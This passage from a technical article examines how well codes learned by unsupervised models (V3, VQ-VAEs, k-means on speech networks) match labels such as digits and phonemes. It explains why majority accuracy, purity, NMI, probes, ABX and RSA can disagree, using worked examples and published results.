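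Speech networks also learn such differences. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) found that allophones form smaller clusters within a phoneme. There are therefore at least two reasonable ways to partition the data, by phoneme or by allophone, and a small codebook might separate two allophones while merging two rare phonemes. *DiscoPhon* points out that even linguists find it hard to say how many phonemes a language has.

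No clustering method is neutral between partitions. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can satisfy three simple requirements at once. Rescaling all the distances shouldn't change the clusters, every partition should be possible for some set of distances, and moving points in the same cluster closer together and points in different clusters farther apart shouldn't change the result. A codebook with K codes fails the second requirement, because choosing K before training rules out every partition with more than K groups.

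### What the impossibility result means for codes

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues gives this objection a precise form for disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of data. It covers two or more independent, continuous factors z, with density

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

As the previous section explained, one-to-one remixes of such factors can leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

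The simplest case has two factors, say a digit's slant z₁ and its width z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new factors are also independent and standard normal, but changing either one changes both slant and width. If one decoder draws digits from slant and width, another can convert u₁ and u₂ back to slant and width and draw the same digits. The two decoders produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method that receives only the images must learn the same representation in both cases, so that representation can't separate both slant from width and u₁ from u₂.

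The theorem doesn't apply directly to a codebook, because digits have no density. If only the digit varies, a one-to-one remix just renumbers the codes, which is harmless. But when another factor also varies, a remix can give different digits the same code, as in the previous section's scrambled codebook, where each code mixed eight digits.

When factors are discrete, unequal frequencies can also rule out remixes, which isn't true of continuous factors. A remix that preserves the distribution can only exchange combinations of digit and ink that are equally common, so if all 80 combinations had different frequencies, no remix would preserve them all. In practice, small differences in frequency would give training little guidance, and the collections in these experiments are often balanced by design.

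The theorem also doesn't explain why V3 confuses 5 with 6, because a remix is one-to-one and so loses no information. V3 probably confuses the two digits because they look alike.

It also does not show that learning without labels is hopeless. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. The model's assumptions select one of many possible solutions, and that solution is the right one only if the data fit the assumptions. V3 uses the same kind of losses on synthetic digits and house numbers, but the house numbers fit its assumptions much less well.

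### Can the assumptions be general?

V3's assumption about how content and style vary doesn't mention digits or phonemes. Wu and colleagues call it "domain-general" and apply it to images, music, animation and speech, with some changes to the settings and data preparation. Its success on the synthetic digits and notes supports that description, but the results on house numbers and speech show that a general assumption can still fit some datasets badly.

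Several theoretical results support the same reply. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that small changes in different factors alter the data in perpendicular directions. Under this and some further conditions, they prove that the data determine the factors, up to their order and the scale used for each. The factors don't have to be independent, but every combination of their values must be possible. Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to claims that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, though it is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which rules out disentanglement only without suitable assumptions.

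An example from Simon and colleagues also shows the limits of this approach. Two coordinates along the sides of a field can describe a ball's position, and so can a distance and an angle. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicular condition. On a rectangular field, only the first allows every combination of values, so Simon and colleagues prefer it. On a fan-shaped field, the same rule would select distance and angle. The preferred concepts therefore depend on the shape of the field, but a person might want either description on either field.

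Other results come closer to discrete codes. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that data can determine which interval a continuous factor falls in, provided the factor's density jumps at the interval boundaries whatever the values of the other factors. For example, slant might have such a boundary at ten degrees if digits of every width were suddenly much rarer beyond that angle. However, *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) specifies that such results apply to continuous factors divided into intervals, not to factors that are discrete to begin with.

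Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) do cover a discrete factor in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*. They assume that a hidden category selects one of several bell-shaped clusters, and that a decoder made of linear pieces turns a point from that cluster into an observation. Under their strongest assumptions, the distribution of the data determines the hidden categories, apart from their numbering, even if nobody knows how many there are. This proves that categories can in principle be learned without labels, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them or that they are the ones people use. For example, if some people cross their 7s and others don't, the true model may have two categories for 7.

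A more suitable assumption might take into account where sounds occur, as the English and Thai "p" sounds suggest. In English, the two variants mostly occur in different surroundings, which determine the one a speaker uses, but in Thai both can occur in the same position and distinguish words. Linguists therefore count them as one phoneme in English and two in Thai. A codebook method could use the same rule, but it would have to learn from the order of the sounds. V3 does not learn from this order, because it encodes each fragment separately and its four losses stay the same when the fragments within a string are shuffled.

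## Does a high codebook accuracy show a one-to-one match?

A high codebook accuracy shows a one-to-one match if the mapping was one-to-one, or if the codebook has no more codes than there are labels. Otherwise, it may be very weak evidence of such a match. Under a majority mapping, larger codebooks tend to score higher even when they split each label across more codes, and a codebook with a separate code for every input scores 100%.

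### Why splitting a code can't lower the score

Suppose we split code k into two codes, a and b, and let m be the label that k occurred with most often. Then

max_y n(k, y) = n(a, m) + n(b, m)

≤ max_y n(a, y) + max_y n(b, y)

The first line holds because every input that had code k now has either a or b. The second holds because a code's most common label is at least as frequent as m. No other code changes, so majority accuracy stays the same or rises.

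Splitting a code in two raises codebook accuracy when the two parts have different most common labels, and leaves it unchanged when the code contains only one label. In the ten-digit example, the merged code A had 100 images of 8 and 100 of 9, and 100 of its images counted as correct. If we split it into one code with 60 images of 8 and 40 of 9, and another with 40 images of 8 and 60 of 9, 120 images count as correct.

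The same argument gives the lowest possible score. Any codebook can be built by repeatedly splitting a single code that covers everything. That single code's score is the share of the most common label, so no codebook can score lower. Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off*, gives this share as the floor for purity, or majority accuracy. At the other extreme, *SOM-VAE* (2018) points out that one cluster per data point has perfect purity but probably isn't informative for most tasks.

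Codes with few images can also be pure by chance. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020) warns that high purity is easy to achieve with few samples per cluster. If the labels of 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, were shuffled at random, majority accuracy would still average about 15% with ten codes of 100 images each, because some digit would be slightly over-represented in each code. It would average about 27% with 100 codes of ten images, 55% with 500 codes of two, and 100% with 1,000 codes of one.

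Accidental purity matters much less in a large test set. On the PhoneNums test set, 40 codes would have 2,500 digits each on average, and accuracy with shuffled labels would be only about 11%. If a 40-code codebook scores close to 100% there, its codes do separate the digits, though it may still use several codes for each digit.

### When there are as many codes as labels

Suppose the ten digits are equally common and the codebook has ten codes. If no code maps to 9, every image of 9 counts as an error and the accuracy is at most 90%. A score above 90% therefore means that every digit has at least one code. With only ten codes, each digit has exactly one, so the majority mapping is one-to-one and the two accuracies are equal.

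For twelve equally common pitches and twelve codes, the threshold is 11/12, or 91.7%. V3 scores 99.8%, well above the threshold, so its codes match the pitches almost one to one, whichever mapping Wu and colleagues used. On digits, V3 scores 89.2%, just below the threshold for that task.

With more codes than labels, even a perfect majority accuracy does not show whether codes and labels match one-to-one. If 40 codes are in use, the one-to-one accuracy could be anything from 25%, if each digit is spread evenly over four codes, to almost 100%, if 30 of the codes are nearly empty.

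### Two codebooks that both score 99.9%

The table compares V3 with the cycle-loss method on PhoneNums, by accuracy and by how well the content vectors retrieve the digit.

| Codebook size | V3 accuracy | V3 retrieval | Cycle-loss accuracy | Cycle-loss retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.2% | 83.2% | 71.0% | 55.1% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% | 52.0% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 86.3% | 99.9% | 53.8% |

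The cycle-loss method's accuracy improves greatly and reaches V3's level, but its retrieval score hardly changes. Wu and colleagues note that some competing methods reach high codebook accuracy with large codebooks but fall behind on retrieval, especially of style. With 40 codes, the cycle-loss style vectors score 31.6% at retrieving the ink, compared with 95.3% for V3.

The likely explanation is that the cycle-loss codebook splits digits over codes that aren't close to each other. The paper doesn't report how many codes each digit uses, but a rough calculation supports this inference. Suppose each digit is spread evenly over several pure codes, and a search from one image returns all the images with the same code first, then everything else in random order. The retrieval score would be about 60% with two codes per digit, 45% with three and 37% with four. The observed 53.8% fits two or three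 unrelated codes per digit, or four codes, some of them neighbours. The calculation can't be exact because the retrieval test seems to use the vectors before quantisation, so two images with the same code may be some distance apart.

V3 probably splits digits too. In the earlier version of the paper, with 40 codes and an accuracy of 1.000, the deviation across ink colours, σ, is 0.045 for V3 and 0.041 for the cycle loss. If each digit had only one code, σ would be zero at perfect accuracy, because a digit would get the same code in every ink. If σ is an average over all cells, it can be at most about 0.07 here, so both values are high. Both codebooks therefore seem to use different codes for the same digit in different inks. But V3's codes for a digit, unlike those of the cycle loss, appear to lie close together, which keeps its retrieval score up.

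At K = 10, the cycle-loss retrieval score is 55.1% in the published version but 14.3% in the earlier one, although accuracy is 71.0% in both. It is therefore unclear whether retrieval was flat across all three sizes. The comparison between 20 and 40 codes is more reliable because accuracy rose by about ten percentage points in both versions without a similar rise in retrieval. Retrieval went from 52.0% to 53.8% in one version and from 56.0% to 50.7% in the other.

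### Why accuracy can also fall as the codebook grows

On musical pitches, V3's accuracy fell from 99.8% with 12 codes to 92.9% with 24 and 90.2% with 48. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers splitting the codes of a single codebook. Wu and colleagues trained a new model for each codebook size, so the 24 codes didn't have to be subdivisions of the 12.

A newly trained codebook can have lower accuracy than one with fewer codes. Suppose a clarinet and a trumpet each play 100 Cs and 100 C sharps. A codebook with two codes, one per pitch, has an accuracy of 100%. A codebook with three codes might use one for the clarinet's C, one for its C sharp, and one for every trumpet note. Half of the trumpet notes would be errors, so the accuracy would be 75%. Splitting the two pitch codes could not have produced this codebook, because its third code contains notes of both pitches.

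Something similar may have happened to V3. When the codebook grew from 12 to 24 codes, the score for retrieving pitch from the content vectors fell from 89.9% to 76.2%, and the score for retrieving instrument from the style vectors fell from 87.5% to 68.9%. V3 apparently separated content from style less cleanly with the larger codebook.

A fall in accuracy is therefore more informative than a rise, because it means that some boundaries in the larger codebook are in different places, whereas finer splitting alone could produce a rise. These changes can be erratic. In the earlier version of the paper, the MINE-based method had a digit accuracy of 40.9% with 10 codes, 25.6% with 20 and 50.6% with 40.

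### Mapping on one set and scoring on another

Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, used a much wider range of codebook sizes and a stricter test. They trained VQ-VAEs on 460 hours of English audiobooks without phoneme labels, with each code covering 40 milliseconds. They then used a small labelled set to map each code to its most likely phoneme out of 41, froze the mapping and scored it on a separate test set.

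| Number of codes | Phoneme accuracy |
|---|---|
| 256 | 58.6% |
| 512 | 61.0% |
| 1,024 | 61.9% |
| 2,048 | 63.3% |
| 4,096 | 63.8% |
| 8,192 | 63.9% |
| 16,384 | 64.3% |
| 32,768 | 64.5% |

Always guessing silence, the most common label, would score 16%. A network with the same encoder design but trained on phoneme labels reached 80%. The codes learned without labels score between these two figures, well away from both.

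Separating the labelled set from the test set matters most for the largest codebooks. Slabbert and colleagues put the same labelled set at 5.4 hours of speech, which is about 490,000 codes at 25 per second. With 256 codes, each code's phoneme is chosen from an average of 1,900 occurrences. With 32,768 codes, the average is 15. If a code occurs only once in the labelled set, its mapping is always right on that set, whatever the code represents, but it is right on the test set only if the code keeps occurring with the same phoneme. Chorowski and colleagues therefore say their score measures "generalization, and not cluster purity", and note that using a different code for every frame would bring it close to random.

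This procedure removes the part of the inflation that comes from accidental purity, but not the part that comes from real splits. If 800 codes all reliably stand for "s", each will get the right label on new recordings, and the score will be as high as if a single code stood for it. The smallest codebook had about six codes per phoneme and the largest had 800. The 64.5% shows that the codes predict phonemes on new speech, but it doesn't measure how many codes a reader would need to learn. Chorowski and colleagues concede that their best results need a set of codes so large that giving each one its own meaning is impractical.

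Most of the gains also came at the smaller sizes. Increasing the codebook from 256 to 4,096 codes added 5.2 percentage points, and another eightfold increase added only 0.7. Chorowski and colleagues observe that the useful size roughly matches the 5,760 sound units in the speech recogniser that supplied their phoneme boundaries. Those units distinguish phonemes by their neighbours, so the extra codes may well describe phonemes in context. Labels also indirectly influenced the codebooks, because the researchers tuned the model's settings to maximise phoneme accuracy.

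Research on sorting words into parts of speech confirms that scoring on separate data solves only part of the problem. In *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) clustered the words of a Wall Street Journal corpus with 45 parts of speech. As they increased the number of clusters from 1 to 200, majority accuracy rose to almost 85%. They then took the mapping from clusters to parts of speech from the first half of the corpus and scored it on the second half. The accuracy curves for the two methods were so close that one hid the other in the graph. The methods gave completely different results only in the extreme case where every word occurrence had its own cluster, with 100% accuracy on the same data and 0% on separate data.

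### Fewer merged codes, more split labels

A larger codebook can split a label across several codes, so researchers also have to measure inverse purity, the share of inputs that have their label's most common code. It falls when labels split. In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) measured the match in both directions, from codes to phonemes and from phonemes to codes, for Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. They got the codes by running k-means on the internal vectors of a speech network, with between 500 and 10,000 clusters.

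| Language | Purity, 500 codes | Purity, 10,000 codes | Inverse purity, 500 codes | Inverse purity, 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 33.6% | 53.9% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Hindi | 29.1% | 52.2% | 12.6% | 4.5% |
| Tamil | 30.3% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Telugu | 31.1% | 50.2% | 15.2% | 4.9% |

Purity rose and inverse purity fell at every step, in all four languages. With 10,000 codes, a phoneme's most common code covers only about 5% of its occurrences, so phonemes must use at least 20 codes each on average. Anyone who saw only the purity column would conclude that the codes were getting closer to phonemes. They were becoming better clues to the phoneme, but the codebook as a whole was moving further from a one-to-one match. (The names can mislead here. Kothari and colleagues call inverse purity "cluster purity", a term that Christodoulopoulos and colleagues use for majority accuracy.)

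Individual codes illustrate both changes. With 500 codes, code 425 was the most common one for both "l" and "s" in Telugu. With 10,000 codes, the two sounds had different most common codes, so that confusion had eased. The vowel "i" had the same most common code in all four languages with 500 codes, but with 10,000 only Tamil and Telugu still shared one, so a reader would have to learn several codes for the same vowel.

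The extra codes were useful for producing speech, even though they can make a codebook harder for a person to read. Kothari and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns codes back into sound, and used a speech recogniser to transcribe the output. When the vocoder received only the codes, the share of Bengali words transcribed wrongly fell from 60.4% with 500 codes to 25.1% with 10,000. This error rate doesn't depend on any mapping from codes to phonemes, so accidental purity can't explain the improvement.

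### Remedies and their costs

The table shows several scores for four imaginary codebooks, again with 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. For the scores on separate images, the codes are assumed to behave the same way on those images, and any code missing from the mapping counts as an error.

| Codebook | Majority accuracy | One-to-one accuracy | Majority mapping, scored on separate images | Majority accuracy with shuffled labels |
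|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code for everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten codes, one per digit | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 15% |
| 40 codes, four equal ones per digit | 100% | 25% | 100% | about 20% |
| 1,000 codes, one per image | 100% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Only the one-to-one mapping distinguishes the second codebook from the third. It is the obvious choice for claiming a one-to-one match, provided that inputs in leftover codes count as errors. Its drawback is that it penalizes every split equally. Four codes for four ways of writing a 7 would lower the accuracy as much as four arbitrary codes, even though a reader might want to distinguish those four ways.

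One-to-one accuracy also depends on K, usually in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, it peaked at around 25 to 30 clusters and then declined, so the best score didn't occur at the right number of clusters, which was 45, one for each part of speech. Putting all words in one cluster is useless, yet it scored 13.97%, compared with 2.42% for 45 random clusters.

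Fixing K makes majority accuracies easier to compare. Slabbert and colleagues did this for spoken words because purity "can be artificially improved by increasing the number of clusters". The speech benchmark *DiscoPhon* also uses a fixed number of units. If K equals the number of labels, a high enough score also guarantees a one-to-one match. But the number of labels is often unknown, and some methods determine the number of clusters themselves. Slabbert and colleagues had to tune their graph-based method until it produced roughly the right number.

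Even with K fixed, two methods can have similar purity but differ greatly in splitting. On the English words, k-means had a purity of 88.4% and the graph-based method 89.6%, but their scores on V-measure, which also penalises splits, were 83.6% and 90.3%. A fixed K also doesn't fix the number of codes in use, so two codebooks with 40 codes aren't directly comparable if half the codes in one are unused.

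Mapping and scoring on separate data requires extra labelled examples, which may be scarce when people want to learn without labels. The problem is worst for rare codes, because the mapping set may contain too few examples of them, or none. The procedure is still worthwhile for large codebooks, as long as nobody takes the result as evidence against splits.

Chance baselines take less work. The share of the most common label takes one line of code to calculate and gives a floor for the accuracy. A score of 64.5% is a stronger result when the floor is 16% than when it is 60%. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the accuracy also accounts for codes with few examples, and needs no retraining. For the 1,000-code codebook in the table, the shuffled score is 100%, so the real score of 100% is no evidence of a match. For the 40-code codebook, the shuffled score is about 20%, and the comparison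 does not reveal that the digits are split across several codes.

The shuffle has to suit the data. In speech, neighbouring frames usually have the same phoneme and often the same code, so they aren't independent examples. Shuffling individual frames breaks up these runs and makes the chance score too low. Shuffling whole stretches of speech would be fairer. Tiffeau-Mayer notes more generally that a correction for chance depends on the assumed model of randomness, and that results with the same corrected score can still differ in how much they mix labels versus split them.

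Plotting accuracy against codebook size K removes the need to justify a single size. The plot is most useful with two lines, one for majority accuracy and one for inverse purity or one-to-one accuracy. If the first rises while the second falls, as in the four Indian languages, the larger codebooks separate labels better but also split them across more codes. If both rise, the codebooks are getting closer to a one-to-one match. Tiffeau-Mayer also recommends reporting two scores, so that readers can weigh them for their own purpose rather than accept the weighting built into a single score.

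The computing time depends on how the codes are made. K-means on a fixed network only needs another clustering for each new size, but V3 and its competitors need a new model, which took Wu and colleagues between 5 and 24 hours to train on one graphics card. Several runs per size would be better still, because a bend in the curve could otherwise come from one unusually good or bad run.

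## Which other measures capture the match, and when do they disagree?

Besides codebook accuracy, researchers measure the match between codes and labels with purity, mutual information, probes and comparisons of distances. These measures disagree mainly because some ignore whether a label is split across several codes, some penalise codes for carrying information about style, and some depend on the length of the inputs. A codebook can therefore rank first on one measure and near the bottom on another, even when both are calculated correctly.

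### Purity and inverse purity

Purity is another name for majority accuracy, which adds up the largest count in each code's row. Inverse purity adds up the largest count in each label's column instead:

inverse purity = (1/N) Σ_y maxₖ n(k, y)

Speech researchers often call purity "phone purity" and inverse purity "cluster purity." In the ten-digit example, purity is 90%. Inverse purity is 96% because 40 images of the digit 1 are outside that digit's most common code. The merger of 8 and 9 doesn't lower inverse purity, since all images of both digits have the same code.

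Like purity, inverse purity does not depend on how the remaining inputs are distributed. If the 40 stray images of 1 were spread over 40 codes instead of sharing code C, inverse purity would still be 96%.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Measures based on entropy use every cell of the table. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a value, in bits:

H(label) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

With ten equally common digits, it is log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. The next step is to find how much uncertainty remains once the code is known. In the ten-digit example, code A leaves a choice between two equally likely digits, which is 1 bit, and the other codes leave no uncertainty. Code A covers 20% of the images, so

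H(label | code) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits

The difference, 3.122 bits, is the mutual information I between codes and labels. Phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI, divides it by the original uncertainty:

PNMI = I / H(label) = 3.122 / 3.322 = 94.0%

Despite its name, PNMI works for any kind of label. It is higher when codes narrow down the label more, but splitting a label into several pure codes doesn't lower it.

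Normalised mutual information (NMI) also takes into account the entropy of the codes. In the example, code A has 20% of the images, B has 6%, C has 4%, and the other seven have 10% each:

H(code) = 0.464 + 0.244 + 0.186 + 7 × 0.332 = 3.219 bits

NMI = 2I / (H(label) + H(code)) = 6.244 / 6.541 = 95.5%

This version of NMI is identical to the V-measure, the harmonic mean of PNMI and its counterpart for codes, I / H(code). The counterpart is 97.0% here, below 100% because knowing that an image shows a 1 still leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether its code is B or C.

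The table shows how these measures respond to different faults.

| Codebook | Purity | Inverse purity | PNMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit example | 90% | 96% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| Same, but 8 and 9 have separate codes | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Same, but every 1 is in code B | 90% | 100% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Each code has 90 images of one digit and 10 of the next | 90% | 90% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
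| Four equal, pure codes per digit | 100% | 25% | 100% | 76.9% |
| One code per image | 100% | 1% | 100% | 50.0% |
| One code for everything | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Giving 8 and 9 separate codes raises purity and PNMI, whereas putting all the 1s under one code raises inverse purity. NMI rises in both cases, so you can't tell from a single NMI score whether a codebook is merging different digits or splitting the same one.

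NMI can also overrate very large codebooks. A codebook with one code per image scores 50%, although its codes would be useless for new images. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) identifies two sources of bias. The mutual information leaves out the information needed to describe the table of counts, which is considerable when there are 1,000 codes. The symmetric normalisation also makes the score depend on the entropy of the algorithm's output. In the paper's tests on algorithms that find communities in networks, these biases significantly affected which algorithm seemed best.

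The second bias is less of a drawback for codebooks. H(code) shouldn't affect a measure of how much the codes reveal about the labels, and PNMI leaves it out. But a measure of whether codes and labels match one to one should fall when a digit is split into four codes, and NMI falls in that case only because H(code) is in its denominator.

### When purity and PNMI reverse a ranking

Suppose one codebook has five codes, each with two digits in equal shares. Another has ten codes, each with 60% of one digit and the rest spread evenly over the other nine.

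| Codebook | Purity | PNMI |
|---|---|---|
| Five codes, two digits each | 50% | 69.9% |
| Ten codes, 60% of one digit each | 60% | 32.6% |

The ten codes score higher on purity, but the five score much higher on PNMI. The ten codes would be better for someone who has to name one digit per code, while the five would be better for someone who can use context to choose between two candidates, because each code rules out the other eight digits for certain.

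### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts the label from a vector z, using a list of weights w_y and a constant b_y for each label:

p(y | z) = exp(w_y · z + b_y) / Σ_v exp(w_v · z + b_v)

The sum runs over all labels v. A probe rewards any information that a weighted sum can extract, whatever else the vector contains.

When the input is a code, a probe is nearly equivalent to the table of counts. *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021) proves this by representing each code as a list of zeros with a single 1. If the weight for label y and code k is the logarithm of the share of inputs assigned code k that have label y, the probe's predicted probabilities equal those shares. Its average loss is then H(label | code), which is 0.2 bits in the ten-digit example. Subtracting this loss from H(label) gives the mutual information.

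Probing the codes therefore adds little to PNMI and purity, so probes are mainly useful on the encoder's output before quantisation.

### ABX discrimination

ABX tests whether two recordings of the same sounds are closer to each other than to a recording that differs in one sound. For example, A and X might be two recordings of "beg", and B a recording of "bag". The error is

- 0 if d(A, X) < d(B, X)
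- ½ if the two distances are equal
- 1 if d(A, X) > d(B, X)

where d is the distance between two representations. Researchers average the error over many such triples, and guessing gives 50%. In the harder version, X comes from a different speaker than A and B.

To compare codes, Higy and colleagues use the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose A has the codes 4 9 2, B has 4 1 2, and X has 4 9 6. The distance from X is one-third to A and two-thirds to B, so X is closer to A and the test succeeds. If the vowel in "beg" is split between codes 9 and 7, and X has 4 7 6 instead, both distances are two-thirds and the tie gives an error of ½.

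ABX on codes thus penalises both mergers and splits without requiring a mapping from codes to phonemes. But an average ABX error doesn't show which codes cause the errors, or whether any code stands for a particular phoneme.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares two sets of distances. Researchers take many pairs of inputs, measure how far apart their codes are and how far apart their labels are, and correlate the results:

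RSA = corr(d_codes(i, j), d_labels(i, j)) over all pairs of inputs i and j

In the ten-digit example, 1 has code B, 2 has code E, and 8 and 9 share code A, so the digit strings 18, 19 and 28 become BA, BA and EA.

| Pair of strings | Distance between labels | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 18 and 28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 19 and 28 | 1 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 0.5, whereas a one-to-one codebook would give 1. RSA doesn't require knowing which code belongs to which phoneme, so the recordings need only a transcript, not the timing of every sound. It also penalises information unrelated to the labels, which a probe could ignore. For example, if the codes depend on the speaker, two people saying the same sentence produce distant code sequences but identical phonemes, which lowers the correlation.

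### Four measures on two speech models

Higy and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure affects conclusions about codebooks. They trained two kinds of speech model with codebooks of 32 to 1,024 codes, repeating each configuration three times. One was a VQ-VAE that learned to reconstruct about 15 hours of speech. The other learned to match about 34 hours of spoken captions to photographs, and had its codebook after the first, second or third recurrent layer. The researchers also scored untrained copies of the networks as baselines.

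| Measure | Best codebook sizes, caption model | Best codebook sizes, VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe and NMI | Mostly large | Little difference |
| RSA | Medium after the first layer | Small |
| ABX | Smaller, depending on the layer | Small |

The measures also ranked codebook positions in the caption model differently. Probe and NMI scores were much lower with the codebook after the third layer than after the first or second, but RSA scores were about the same after the second and third. On ABX, the VQ-VAE with 1,024 codes did about as well as an untrained network, whereas the VQ-VAE's probe and NMI scores barely changed with codebook size.

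Higy and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to information about the speaker. A separate classifier identified speakers best from codes taken after the first layer, and did better with larger codebooks. Codes taken after the third layer contained effectively no speaker information. This would explain why the third layer did relatively well on RSA, and why medium codebooks did best on it after the first layer. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it on artificial codes with a known amount of speaker information, which they suggest as future work.

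They have stronger evidence that the length of the recordings matters. They had calculated RSA on whole captions but ABX on three-phoneme segments, and for the caption model the correlation between the two scores was only 0.16. When they recalculated RSA on the short segments, the correlation rose to 0.93. The network might have handled short recordings badly because it had learned from full captions. To check, they encoded whole captions and cut out the codes for each segment, but the correlation with RSA on whole captions was still only 0.14.

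The edit distance helps explain this. A three-phoneme segment has few codes, and with a codebook of 1,024, two recordings of the same word may have none in common. The distance is then 1, the maximum, whether or not the words match, and an ABX test with two equal distances counts as half an error. Higy and colleagues found that distances were bunched near the maximum for short segments and large codebooks. The VQ-VAE didn't show the same conflict between ABX and RSA, possibly because each of its codes depends on only a short stretch of sound.

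They therefore recommend NMI or probes for short segments, especially when codebooks differ in size. That is sensible for measuring phoneme information, though codebook size causes problems for both measures too. With 40 equally common phonemes and 1,024 equally common codes, NMI can't exceed 0.69 even if each code corresponds to only one phoneme.

The match was moderate at best on any measure. The highest RSA correlations were around 0.3, and the highest NMI was slightly above 0.25. These models are old and were trained on little speech, so their scores are a poor guide to current networks, but the reasons the measures disagree still apply.

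### Disagreements at a fixed codebook size

Measures can also disagree when every codebook has the same size. *SpidR* (2025) introduces a speech network of that name and compares nine sets of units, each with 256 codes. The table shows four of them. The last column shows how accurately a language model trained on the codes tells real words from similar invented ones, where guessing scores 50%.

| Units | ABX error | PNMI | Real-word test |
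|---|---|---|---|
| SpidR, own codebook | 6.31% | 0.602 | 69.78% |
| SpidR, k-means | 7.20% | 0.636 | 71.89% |
| WavLM, k-means | 7.01% | 0.667 | 69.74% |
| HuBERT, k-means | 7.32% | 0.637 | 65.50% |

Of the nine codebooks, SpidR's own has the lowest ABX error but only the seventh-highest PNMI. WavLM has the highest PNMI, and SpidR's k-means codes give the best language model. HuBERT and the SpidR k-means codes have almost the same PNMI, yet their real-word scores differ by more than six percentage points.

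*Kanade* (2026), which presents a system for turning speech into codes, reports a similar mismatch. Its codes gave the best speech recognition in its comparison, but not the best ABX or PNMI. It also cites an earlier experiment in which PNMI peaked early in training and then fell, while the word error rate of a recogniser trained on the codes improved. The paper concludes that ABX and PNMI may not be enough to judge codes for later use. This is reasonable because a recogniser can combine several codes to identify a word, while PNMI is calculated from one code at a time.

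Timing is another source of disagreement. PNMI compares codes and phonemes frame by frame, so a code that consistently starts 20 milliseconds late loses points even if the order of the sounds is perfect. *DiscoPhon* therefore also reports the phone error rate. After mapping codes to phonemes and collapsing repeats, it counts the edits needed to correct the transcript:

phone error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of true phonemes

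This rate is very sensitive to codes that flicker. Suppose an "s" lasts five frames, and the mapped codes are s s z s s. Four of the five frames are correct, but the transcript is "s z s". That is two insertions for one true phoneme, an error rate of 200%. The next table compares three networks after further training on ten hours of each test language. Its ABX scores use the vectors before quantisation.

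| Network and original training data | PNMI | Phone error rate | ABX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpidR, 3,966 languages | 64.6% | 65.4% | 6.4% |
| SpidR, fewer languages | 64.4% | 61.7% | 5.1% |
| HuBERT, fewer languages | 57.6% | 98.0% | 5.5% |

The two SpidR networks are nearly tied on PNMI, but the second is better on both other measures. HuBERT beats the first SpidR network on ABX but has a far higher phone error rate. Its vectors distinguish the sounds well, so the problem is probably that they aren't converted into a steady sequence of codes. *DiscoPhon* notes that HuBERT tends to divide speech into too many segments.

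### Four properties of a good measure

One way to choose between measures is to decide in advance which of two codebooks should score higher. Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, use four such tests from research on clustering:

- **Homogeneity.** Separating a merged code into pure codes should raise the score.
- **Completeness.** Joining two pure codes for the same label should raise the score.
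- **Rag bag.** A stray input should do less harm in a code that is already a jumble than in a clean one.
- **Size against quality.** One small error in a large label should cost less than many errors in small labels. For example, separating one input from a label of five should cost less than splitting four labels of two inputs each.

Purity and inverse purity together satisfy only the constraints of homogeneity and size against quality. They can fail completeness because inverse purity depends only on the largest code for each label. If images of the digit 1 are split into codes of 60, 20 and 20, merging the two smaller codes leaves both measures unchanged.

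NMI satisfies every property except rag bag. To see why that property is difficult, suppose one code has nine images of the same symbol and another has nine images of nine different symbols. A stray image of a new symbol, which used to have its own code, moves to one of them. Whichever code it joins, purity loses one correct image and the total uncertainty about the labels rises by the same amount, because the increase in uncertainty depends only on the size of that code.

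A pair of measures called BCubed precision and recall satisfies all four properties. Precision takes each input in turn, finds the share of inputs with the same code that also have the same label, and averages these shares. Recall finds the share of inputs with the same label that also have the same code:

BCubed precision = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_y n(k, y)² / n(k)

BCubed recall = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_y n(k, y)² / n(y)

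Moving the stray image into the clean code lowers the sum of the precisions by 1.8, compared with only 1 for the jumbled code, because the precision of all nine images already in the clean code falls slightly. In the ten-digit example, BCubed precision is 90% and recall is 95.2%.

| Measure | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size against quality |
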